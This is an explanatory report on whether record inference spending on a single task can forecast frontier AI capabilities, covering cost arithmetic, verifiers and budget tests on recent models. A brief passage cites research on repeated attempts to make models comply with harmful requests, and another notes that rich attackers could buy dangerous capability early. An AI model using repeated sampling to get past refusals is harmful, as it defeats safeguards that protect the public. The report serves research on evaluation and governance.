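# The largest inference expenditure on a single task as a leading indicator of frontier AI capabilities

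## The indicator and what it is meant to forecast

Developers of AI models use computing power in two phases. During training, they feed a model vast amounts of text and practice problems and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until that output improves. During inference, someone runs the finished model on a task, and the parameters stay fixed. The developer pays for a training run once, but inference adds a cost every time someone uses the model. Since OpenAI announced its "reasoning" model o1 in September 2024, users have had more say in how much inference to buy, because such models do better on many problems when they run for longer or when many copies work on the same problem.

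Using an AI model usually costs very little, but occasionally someone spends a great deal on one problem. The largest such sum might work as a leading indicator, a quantity that changes before the thing one wants to forecast, as the number of building permits changes before the number of finished houses. Here, the aim is to forecast what AI systems will be able to do and when they will do it at a price that ordinary users pay.

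### Tokens, agents and units of spending

A language model reads text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and writes its output one token at a time. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software (the "scaffold") carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result and writes its next command. The loop has no natural limit on the number of tokens.

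*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes two ways of using a larger budget. An agent can use it serially, on one long attempt in which it can explore and fix its mistakes, or in parallel, on several shorter attempts, one of which may succeed. AISI also found that agents need more tokens for longer jobs. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. The data cover only cyber-security and software tasks, and they scatter widely around this trend.

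Tokens are the easiest unit to count, since the software that runs a model can log them, but they are a poor unit for comparing models. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, explains that the computing needed to process a token grows in proportion to the size of the model, at least when the context is short. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed some 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The token count fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each of the newer model's tokens cost more.

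Expenditure measured in dollars can be compared with wages and with what a buyer could afford. But outsiders usually know only the list-price cost, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the developer's public price. A developer running its own model on its own chips pays a different amount. And because prices fall, the largest expenditure can stay flat in dollars for two years while the amount of inference it buys rises steeply.

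Hours are an ambiguous measure, since a hundred agents working for one hour use a hundred agent-hours but only one hour of clock time. Clock time still matters when work must be done in sequence. In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Noam Brown, an OpenAI research scientist who works on inference scaling, said that the only way to be sure what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month.

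Floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that chips perform, come closest to a physical measure. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter per token, so one with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP on a billion tokens. But developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, so outsiders usually have to guess the model's size to estimate the FLOP. For a record that people want to follow over years, dollars seem the least bad choice, provided the model and token count are reported with the amount.

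### What belongs in the sum

Single-task expenditure is everything spent on inference for one task, and the record expenditure at a given date is the largest single-task expenditure known by then. A task here is one stated goal with a recognisable end, such as proving a theorem, rebuilding a program or breaking into a network. A benchmark of 500 questions is therefore 500 tasks, and a company's annual bill for coding agents covers thousands of tasks.

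What counts as a single task remains unclear, because "write an operating system" is one goal that contains many smaller ones. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for a large expenditure. The task may be long, in which case a person would also have charged more for it. Or the model may be near the limit of its ability, so that each further gain on the same task costs more than the last. If a record doubles because someone chose a task twice as long, a forecaster learns little about that limit. Each entry in a list of records therefore needs an estimate of how long the task would take a skilled person.

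The sum should include failed and parallel attempts at the task. Suppose each attempt costs $50 and one in a hundred succeeds. The successful attempt's transcript shows a cost of $50, but a person who wants the result should expect to pay $5,000. Attempts on other problems should not be included, though they affect how to interpret the result. Brown told No Priors that OpenAI ran a new internal model "through some problems", and that the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known question in geometry, on a low budget. Without knowing how many problems the company tried, nobody can tell how often such a budget is enough.

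A good record lists human help separately from inference, because help can replace a large amount of inference. After OpenAI's announcement, people obtained the same disproof from GPT-5.5, a model already on public sale. They asked it for possible strategies, picked a promising one and told it to continue. Brown's rough guess was that a scaffold exploring every strategy without such steering would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000, so a few human choices may have saved most of that cost.

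The same distinction applies to checking answers. Tokens that a model uses to grade candidate answers count as inference expenditure. The weeks a mathematician spends reading a proof are labour and are recorded separately, as is computing that the agent orders but does not itself run on, such as a trial training run in machine-learning research. For this reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separates token cost, experiment cost and human labour in *Expenditure horizon* (2026).

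Record spending on a single task and average spending per query measure very different things. According to an undated, machine-made summary on the site TubeGraph of another podcast, Brown put an ordinary ChatGPT query at about a penny and said that people would pay millions for answers to the most important problems, a gap of eight orders of magnitude. The penny figure is rough and the source is weak, but even a hundredfold error would leave a gap of at least six orders of magnitude. Average spending reflects millions of easy questions from people who want quick answers, so it could stay flat while the range of what a determined buyer can obtain grows quickly.

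### From an expensive success to a cheap one

The case for the indicator is that more spending raises the chance that a given model succeeds at a hard task, and that the cost of reaching a given result then falls year after year. If both are true, a buyer with a large budget can reach a result before people with ordinary budgets can.

How long before is a matter of arithmetic. Let C be the cost of the earliest documented success, the first demonstration; let B be an ordinary budget; and let the cost fall by a factor f each year. The lead time between the first demonstration and ordinary availability is then

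L = ln(C/B) / ln(f) years.

Epoch AI estimates that f, the factor by which the price falls each year, is very roughly 5 to 10. In its example, an AI can first replicate a web interface for a complex economic model for $50,000. At the faster rate, the price falls to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, reaching $500 takes almost three years. Epoch AI attributes the decline to smaller models that learn from larger ones, shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper chips. It also warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models, which tend to be brittle on other tasks.

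Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same reasoning to a real case in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord assumed that costs fall fourfold a year, which would close the gap in five years, so he concluded that the result was a glimpse of what $3 a puzzle should buy in 2030. This estimate depends heavily on f. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites measured price declines of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. At those rates, a thousandfold gap closes in between one year and a little over three.

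The first step is the most open to doubt. Brown pointed out that running a model for longer soon stops helping on some questions. A model that does not know Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, for example, will not recall it after a week. A sudoku is at the other extreme, because random guessing eventually solves it and anyone can check the result. Most tasks fall somewhere between. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) takes the more sceptical view that agents can do most tasks either more cheaply than a person or not at all, so spending more soon stops helping. If Cunningham is right, few results will ever go through a stage of being possible but expensive, and an indicator that depends on that stage will have little to measure. This finding is compatible with AISI's, however, because a run can exceed an evaluator's usual limit many times over and still cost less than an expert's fee.

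The indicator also depends on an unstated condition, that somebody pays for the expensive attempt. The Erdős case suggests that often nobody does. If Brown's guess is right, anyone with $100,000 and a suitable scaffold could have gotten the disproof from GPT-5.5 before OpenAI's newer model found it cheaply. The capability would then have existed at a high price without appearing in any record of spending. Brown said that new models arrive every two or three months and cut the cost of such a result by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100, which gives people a good reason to wait.

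### Three claims that can fail separately

People who find the reasoning attractive may have any of three claims in mind:

- (a) An expensive success shows what will later be cheap.
- (b) Growth in the record predicts when new capabilities will first appear.
- (c) Both of these hold for dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones.

Claim (a) has the most direct support. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that if price trends hold, anything AI can do today will soon be very cheap. The claim requires only that AI has already succeeded at the task and that the price keeps falling.

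Claim (b) requires much more, because it concerns results that nobody has yet obtained. Suppose a certain result would cost $100 million today, and the record expenditure is $1 million. If costs fall fivefold a year and the record doesn't grow, the cost will fall to the record in just under three years. If the record also doubles annually, the two will meet in two years. The difficulty is estimating the $100 million figure. In a July 2026 note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) defines the expenditure at a fixed score as the least spending at which a model reaches that score, and observes that this figure is finite only if the model can reach the score. A capability beyond the model's plateau, the level at which more inference stops helping, therefore has no cost from which to extrapolate.

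One way around this is to treat extra inference as a substitute for a better model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, proposes that one could preview GPT-5 by giving GPT-4 a hundred times the inference. A commenter replied that no amount of inference would let GPT-2, a model from 2019, solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Brown's remark that spending $10 million on GPT-3 would have achieved little more than spending $10 supports the commenter's point. Extra inference does seem to work as a substitute when the gap between models is smaller. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that models with less training compute needed about ten times the tokens to match models one compute band higher on a test of reasoning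 over long texts. A costly run may therefore preview the next model or two, but is unlikely to preview a model several generations later.

Growth in the record can mislead in another way. Ord has argued that if the cost of the longest tasks AI can do rises faster than their length, part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending. A rising record would then partly reflect how much money someone can spend.

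Claim (c) has a precedent in work on training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) models what happens when training gets cheaper. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each budget buys more performance than before (the performance effect). The largest investors therefore tend to encounter dangerous capabilities first, and others follow as costs fall.

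Spending on inference affects who can reach a capability first. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), also by Ord, gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the inference might then perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷. That much extra inference is unaffordable across all of a model's uses but possible for a handful of important tasks, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that some misuse, such as gaining information about chemical or biological weapons, needs only a handful. The same report also sees an advantage in high costs, because systems that cost more to run than human labour could be available for safety research before they transform the economy. That advantage shrinks where one success is enough to do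 harm, because a rich attacker need not wait for the price to fall.

### Brown's $10 million and the missing proposal

In a 2026 essay, Brown drew public attention to the gap between the inference used in evaluations and the more than $10 million of inference that a state could put into one task. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown added that single-number benchmarks obscure trends that matter for safety, and made proposals for evaluations and for developers' safety frameworks. In the No Priors interview, Brown compared budgets of $10, $10,000 and $10 million, and said that a current model can do more with each larger budget. AISI's evidence supports the lower part of that range. Its earlier cyber tests stopped at 2.5 million tokens per task, but AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make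 productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical evaluation settings allow. The $10 million figure describes what a state could afford and does not measure what that much inference would achieve.

Brown is concerned with how to evaluate a model, and nobody appears to have proposed tracking the record expenditure as an indicator in its own right. The idea combines Brown's point about budgets, Ord's reading of expensive results as previews, Epoch AI's price trends and the diffusion model of Pilz and colleagues. The nearest existing measure is METR's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which human experts become more cost-effective than AI agents at improving a result. METR illustrated it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An evaluator can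 estimate the horizon without anyone setting a spending record. The horizon also affects how high the record is likely to go, since a buyer has little reason to spend more than that on AI unless no person can do the task or the buyer wants to keep people out of it.

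## How extra inference raises the chance of solving one task

How much a larger budget helps depends on how the buyer spends it and whether anyone can recognise a correct answer.

### Ways to spend a budget

The simplest way to use extra inference is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, showed that the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose steadily with the amount of inference. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful outputs, had taught o1 to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the first failed. Extra tokens therefore gave it more chances to recover from a bad start.

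An agent can also spend its budget on longer work with tools, such as running a program, reading the error and fixing the code. A long run eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The scaffold can then replace older material with a summary, which is called compaction. Poor handling of this memory can waste much of the budget. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, until OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning in context and turned on compaction. Its scores then tripled, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. When an evaluator finds that performance has plateaued, the cause may therefore be the scaffold rather than the model.

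A third option is to attempt the problem many times from scratch. A language model picks each token partly at random, so two attempts can take different routes. Attempts can run in parallel, which saves time but not necessarily tokens. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared longer reasoning with parallel attempts on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using a model with 32 billion parameters. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but parallel attempts with a vote on the answer could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. A buyer with a deadline may therefore choose the method that uses more tokens, so two spending records of the same dollar amount may represent different amounts of useful work.

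Independent repeated attempts use as much compute on unpromising solutions as on promising ones. A search guided by a verifier scores partial solutions and uses more of the compute on the better ones. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested this kind of search and a method in which the model adapts its answers during the attempt. Choosing the method based on each problem's difficulty made inference more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and keeping the best.

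Finally, agents can work as a group and exchange results, so that when one finds that an approach fails, the others can avoid it. There is less evidence on this method than on the others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) cites studies of such groups which found that results depend on the scaffold and on how much the agents differ, as well as on their number. If all copies of an agent share a mistaken assumption, a hundred may do little better than ten.

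### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Independent attempts are the easiest case to analyse. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds and c the cost of an attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The coverage, which is the probability that at least one succeeds, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Now suppose the buyer keeps trying and stops at the first success. The first attempt costs c. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the buyer is back at the beginning with the same expected cost still to come. If E is the expected cost, then E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives

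expected cost per success = c/p.

If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and each attempt costs $10, a buyer needs 693 attempts, or $6,930, for an even chance of at least one success. The expected cost of continuing until the first success is higher, at $10,000, because a few unlucky buyers pay far more than the typical one. A $10,000 budget gives a 63% chance of success, and a 95% chance takes about $30,000.

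A single recorded success gives only a rough estimate of a method's expected cost, which matters to anyone who bases a forecast on it. In this example, the buyer has a 5% chance of succeeding within about the first $520 and a 5% chance of still trying after spending $30,000. A first demonstration that cost $500 could therefore be a lucky result from a process that costs twenty times as much on average.

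By the same formula, a modest improvement in a model can make an expensive result cheap. If a new model succeeds once in a hundred attempts instead of once in a thousand, at the same price per attempt, the expected cost falls from $10,000 to $1,000. On an ordinary test with one attempt per task, the same improvement would only raise the score from 0.1% to 1%, which few evaluators would notice.

### Impossible tasks and shared failures

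If p is zero, (1 − p)^k equals one for every k, so coverage stays at zero whatever the budget. With text, p is almost never exactly zero. *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that any model giving every sequence of tokens some probability will eventually write any answer. But this could take more attempts than anyone could pay for. In the paper's tests, the Pythia models, a family of small language models, solved no problems in CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The team thought this was probably because Pythia's training data contained too little code.

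Failures alone can't show whether a task is impossible for a model or just very expensive. Ten thousand failures at one problem make it unlikely that p, the chance of success per attempt, is above about 3 in 10,000, but they would be expected whether p is one in a million or zero. At $10 an attempt, those failures would cost $100,000 and show only that the expected cost of a success is probably more than $33,000. When a record expenditure fails to solve a task, it therefore gives a probable lower limit on the cost of solving it, but not an estimate.

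The formula is also wrong when attempts tend to fail together, which can happen even if the random draws are independent, because all the attempts share a model, a prompt and a task. A buyer might think there is a 10% chance that the model has the right idea for a proof, in which case each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, and a 90% chance that it lacks the idea and can never succeed. The average success probability is again one in a thousand, so the formula gives a 50% chance of success after 693 attempts. The true chance is about 10%, and further spending cannot raise it above that. After 500 failures, the buyer should put the chance that the model has the right idea at less than 0.1%, and should stop.

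Real data show the same effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, has an average success rate of 27% on a sample of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates from the measured success rates that ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding attempts from a second model, such as Google's Gemma-7B, gives limited help because the two models mostly fail on the same problems. Their success rates have a correlation of 0.80 across problems.

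### One task and the average of many

Results from 2024 made inference scaling look regular. Brown and colleagues gave several models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, beating the best single-attempt system of the time, at 43%. Two months later, OpenAI's chart for o1 showed a similar trend as the model reasoned for longer.

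A straight line for a benchmark doesn't imply a straight line for any one task in it. Consider five tasks, on which a model succeeds with probability 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in 100,000. The coverage formula gives these values:

| Attempts per task | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |
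| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 75% |

Each tenfold increase in spending raises the average success rate by 20 percentage points. The chance of solving any single task rises from 10% to nearly 100% over a hundredfold range of spending, and barely changes outside that range. The average rises steadily because that range falls at different spending levels for different tasks.

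Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that for any one problem, the probability that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The average failure rate across a benchmark shrinks much more slowly, as a power law k^(−b), if the benchmark has enough very hard problems. Specifically, the density of problems with success probability p must behave like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. The team confirmed the pattern on 128 mathematics problems. They also explained an exception among attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests. One Llama model's average failure rate fell faster than any power law because the test set contained no prompts that the model strongly resisted. Power-law scaling therefore depends partly on which tasks a benchmark contains. If spending ten times as much raises a benchmark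 score by 20 points, an evaluator can't assume a similar gain on one theorem or one network intrusion, where the same increase may make no difference or may be enough to solve the task.

Few curves show how the chance of solving a single hard task changes with the amount of inference. After its model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, OpenAI (2026) ran its models on that problem again with varying amounts of inference and charted how often they succeeded. Forecasts based on record spending need this kind of data, though OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it.

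In his Forethought essay on charts with a logarithmic cost axis, Ord argued that the straight lines are less encouraging than they look. Each equal step up in score multiplies the cost by the same factor, so a line that looks like steady progress represents exponentially rising costs. OpenAI's chart for o1 had no numbers on its cost axis, and its line resembled those from simply repeating attempts. Ord guessed that o1 did better than repeated attempts but found little in the published data to prove it. In his view, a new model that only moves the curve to the left, making every score cheaper by a constant factor, is a lesser achievement than one with a steeper curve or a higher plateau. Both kinds of change matter for the indicator, because a shift to the left makes expensive results cheap, while a higher plateau allows results that the older model could not reach at any cost.

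### Recognising a rare success

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but a buyer also has to identify the correct attempt. This is easy for formal proofs, because a proof checker such as Lean automatically accepts correct proofs and rejects faulty ones. Unit tests provide a similar but less reliable check for software. With a good verifier, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can still solve the task, given enough attempts.

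Without an automatic way to check answers, extra attempts soon add little. Brown and colleagues tested the two usual substitutes on mathematics problems: a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, and a reward model, which is trained to score answers. As attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share solved by the best of these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. If the correct answer appears in 1% of attempts and some wrong answer in 20%, more attempts only make a majority vote more certain to pick a wrong answer.

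How much o1 gained from extra attempts depended on the test and on how the final answer was chosen. On AIME, it scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, a vote among 64 attempts raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. OpenAI also tested a version of o1 with further programming training on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose the 50 submissions allowed per problem from a larger set, compared with an average of 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The model could therefore write solutions good enough for a gold medal, but it couldn't identify enough of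 them to reach that score with 50 submissions per problem.

Most real verifiers fall between a proof checker and a vote in reliability. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that if a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, repeated attempts can't raise accuracy above a certain limit, whatever the budget. On two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm of accepting a wrong program.

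Iyengar gives an exact formula for this ceiling. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. On one task, as the number of attempts grows, the probability that the accepted answer is correct approaches

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

If the model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a verifier that never rejects a correct answer but wrongly accepts 1% of bad ones, the chance that the selected answer is correct cannot rise above about 9%, because false successes outnumber true ones ten to one. The limit rises to 50% if the verifier accepts 0.1% of bad answers, and to 99% if it accepts 0.001%. The verifier's error rate must therefore be well below the model's success rate, so a lower success rate requires a better verifier. Very large numbers of attempts make sense mainly where checking is nearly perfect, as with formal proofs or a program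 that either breaks into a machine or does not.

Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier rejects half of all correct answers at random and never accepts a wrong one, the buyer needs twice as many attempts, but the maximum success rate stays at 100%. Systematic rejection is worse, because more attempts may not help if the verifier keeps rejecting the same kinds of correct answer. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

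Adding more judges may not fix a weak verifier, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling when it increases the ratio of false acceptances to true ones, as it did on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that such solutions persisted as the number of attempts grew and were more common on harder benchmarks.

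A human expert can serve as the verifier, but the labour can cost far more than the inference. If the expert charges $100 to check each candidate in the example above, the expected cost per success rises from $10,000 to $110,000. A buyer without an automatic verifier will therefore do better to spend on a few long attempts than on thousands of short ones.

### How far inference can replace training

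Whether an expensive run today shows what a later model will be able to do depends on how well inference substitutes for training. The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), for which Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The models used AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so Jones could vary the amount of training and the size of the search separately. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training compute made up for a search about fifteen times smaller. Jones thought the two trade so readily because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

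Each trained model's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so extra search could replace only a limited amount of training. Hex is also a favourable case because it has simple rules and an unambiguous winner. For a wider range of systems, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute can cut training compute by about a factor of 10, according to Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Epoch AI adds that this substitution works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

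Language models show the same partial substitution. Brown and colleagues found that within a family of models, the coverage curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly by a sideways shift on the logarithmic axis, so a weaker model behaves like a stronger one that has made fewer attempts. Making more attempts with a cheaper model can save money. Five attempts per problem with a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. But on CodeContests, the larger of two Llama models was almost always more cost-effective. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* reports that extra inference let a small model beat one 14 times larger at equal total compute, but only on problems where the small model already had some success.

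Ruiloba Portilla's own analysis of more recent models gives a similar result. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the leading models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,000. The ratio of about 14 is close to Jones's figure for Hex. The comparison pools different models from different developers, so it can't isolate the effect of training compute. A closer comparison is between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which was trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token, while on tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Extra inference is therefore a poor substitute for training on some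 of the hard tasks where a buyer would most want a substitute.

Suppose a future model with ten times the training compute will solve a certain task for $100, and that a unit of computing costs the same for both models. Today's model would need about $1,500 at Jones's rate, or $10,000 at the upper end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range. If the future model instead had 100 times the training compute, today's model would need roughly $22,500 to $1 million. A buyer with $1 million could therefore preview how a model with perhaps 100 or 1,000 times the training compute would do on the task, provided that today's model has some chance of solving it and a verifier can confirm the solution.

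Beyond that, performance is likely to plateau. Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau in every release period examined, although on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before reaching it. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that these limits somewhat weaken Ord's example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performing like one trained with 10²⁷. Later models also benefit from better data and training methods, and if these supply an idea that today's model lacks, no number of attempts by today's model will compensate for its absence.

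## Budget tests on frontier models in software, mathematics and medicine

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of larger budgets on recent models. It gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per run, far more than evaluators usually allow. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

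The team used five benchmarks. In TerminalBench, an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, and in SWE-Bench Pro, it makes changes to real software projects. The team used 12 mathematics problems from FrontierMath. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many disciplines, and the team removed the multiple-choice ones because a model with many tries could guess the answers. In HealthBench, a model replies to a medical conversation, and a second model grades the reply against criteria that physicians wrote.

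Each model made ten runs at every task. In five runs, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. A run could include up to 999 submissions, but the software ended it if the model kept submitting equivalent answers. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model couldn't identify which one.

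### Gains and plateaus

The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the team's cap. Leaderboards for the two software benchmarks limit time or turns rather than tokens, so the team estimated how many tokens the most generous limits would allow. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
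|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench from a larger budget looks small only because the benchmark's usual budget is already close to the cap. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. AISI reports a larger gain for the two software benchmarks, about 25%, because it measures from 1 million tokens. Both figures are consistent with the same curve. The FrontierMath gain is much less certain than it appears in the table, because it has a margin of ±11.0 points and rests on only 12 problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

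McFadyen and colleagues consider a model's score to have levelled off if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

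Most failed runs stopped well before they had used all their tokens. On FrontierMath with feedback, 30% of runs ended because the model was repeating itself, and only 5% because it had used its whole budget. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam were 46% and 4%, and for SWE-Bench Pro 31% and 0.3%. The gap was smaller on TerminalBench, at 21% and 13%. A plateau in these data therefore usually means that the model had stopped producing new answers under a simple scaffold. Software that prompted it to try different approaches might move the plateau, so the team describes its results as a lower bound.

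Telling the model whether each answer was correct made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. Runs on FrontierMath and HealthBench achieved nine-tenths of their gain from resubmission within three submissions, while runs on Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13.

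The paper lists a cost of about $80 for a run of up to 100 million tokens on a cyber-security test. At the same price per token, even a run that reached the 30-million-token cap would cost about $24. Brown's $10 million is about 400,000 times as much, so the experiment shows how models respond at the bottom of the range that matters for record spending.

### One long run or ten short ones

The team also used its data to compare one run using the whole budget with ten independent runs using a tenth of it each. The ten runs count as a success if any of them succeeds.

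| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, the agent works with tools and each run must be fairly long to make progress, so splitting a small budget across ten runs leaves them all too short. Parallel runs work much better for questions that need only an answer, but the buyer benefits only if there is a way to identify the correct answer.

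Errors by the judge may also explain part of the 28-point gain on HealthBench. The team turned the benchmark's continuous marks into passes and fails at a threshold of 0.38, and when two stronger judges re-marked a sample, the original judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because they are as often too low as too high. They would cancel in an average, but the best of ten noisy marks tends to be one that the judge set too high. This is much less of a concern for Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

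On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. If this continues, record expenditures will increasingly go to long runs, which take more clock time and are harder to model than the independent attempts for which the coverage formula holds.

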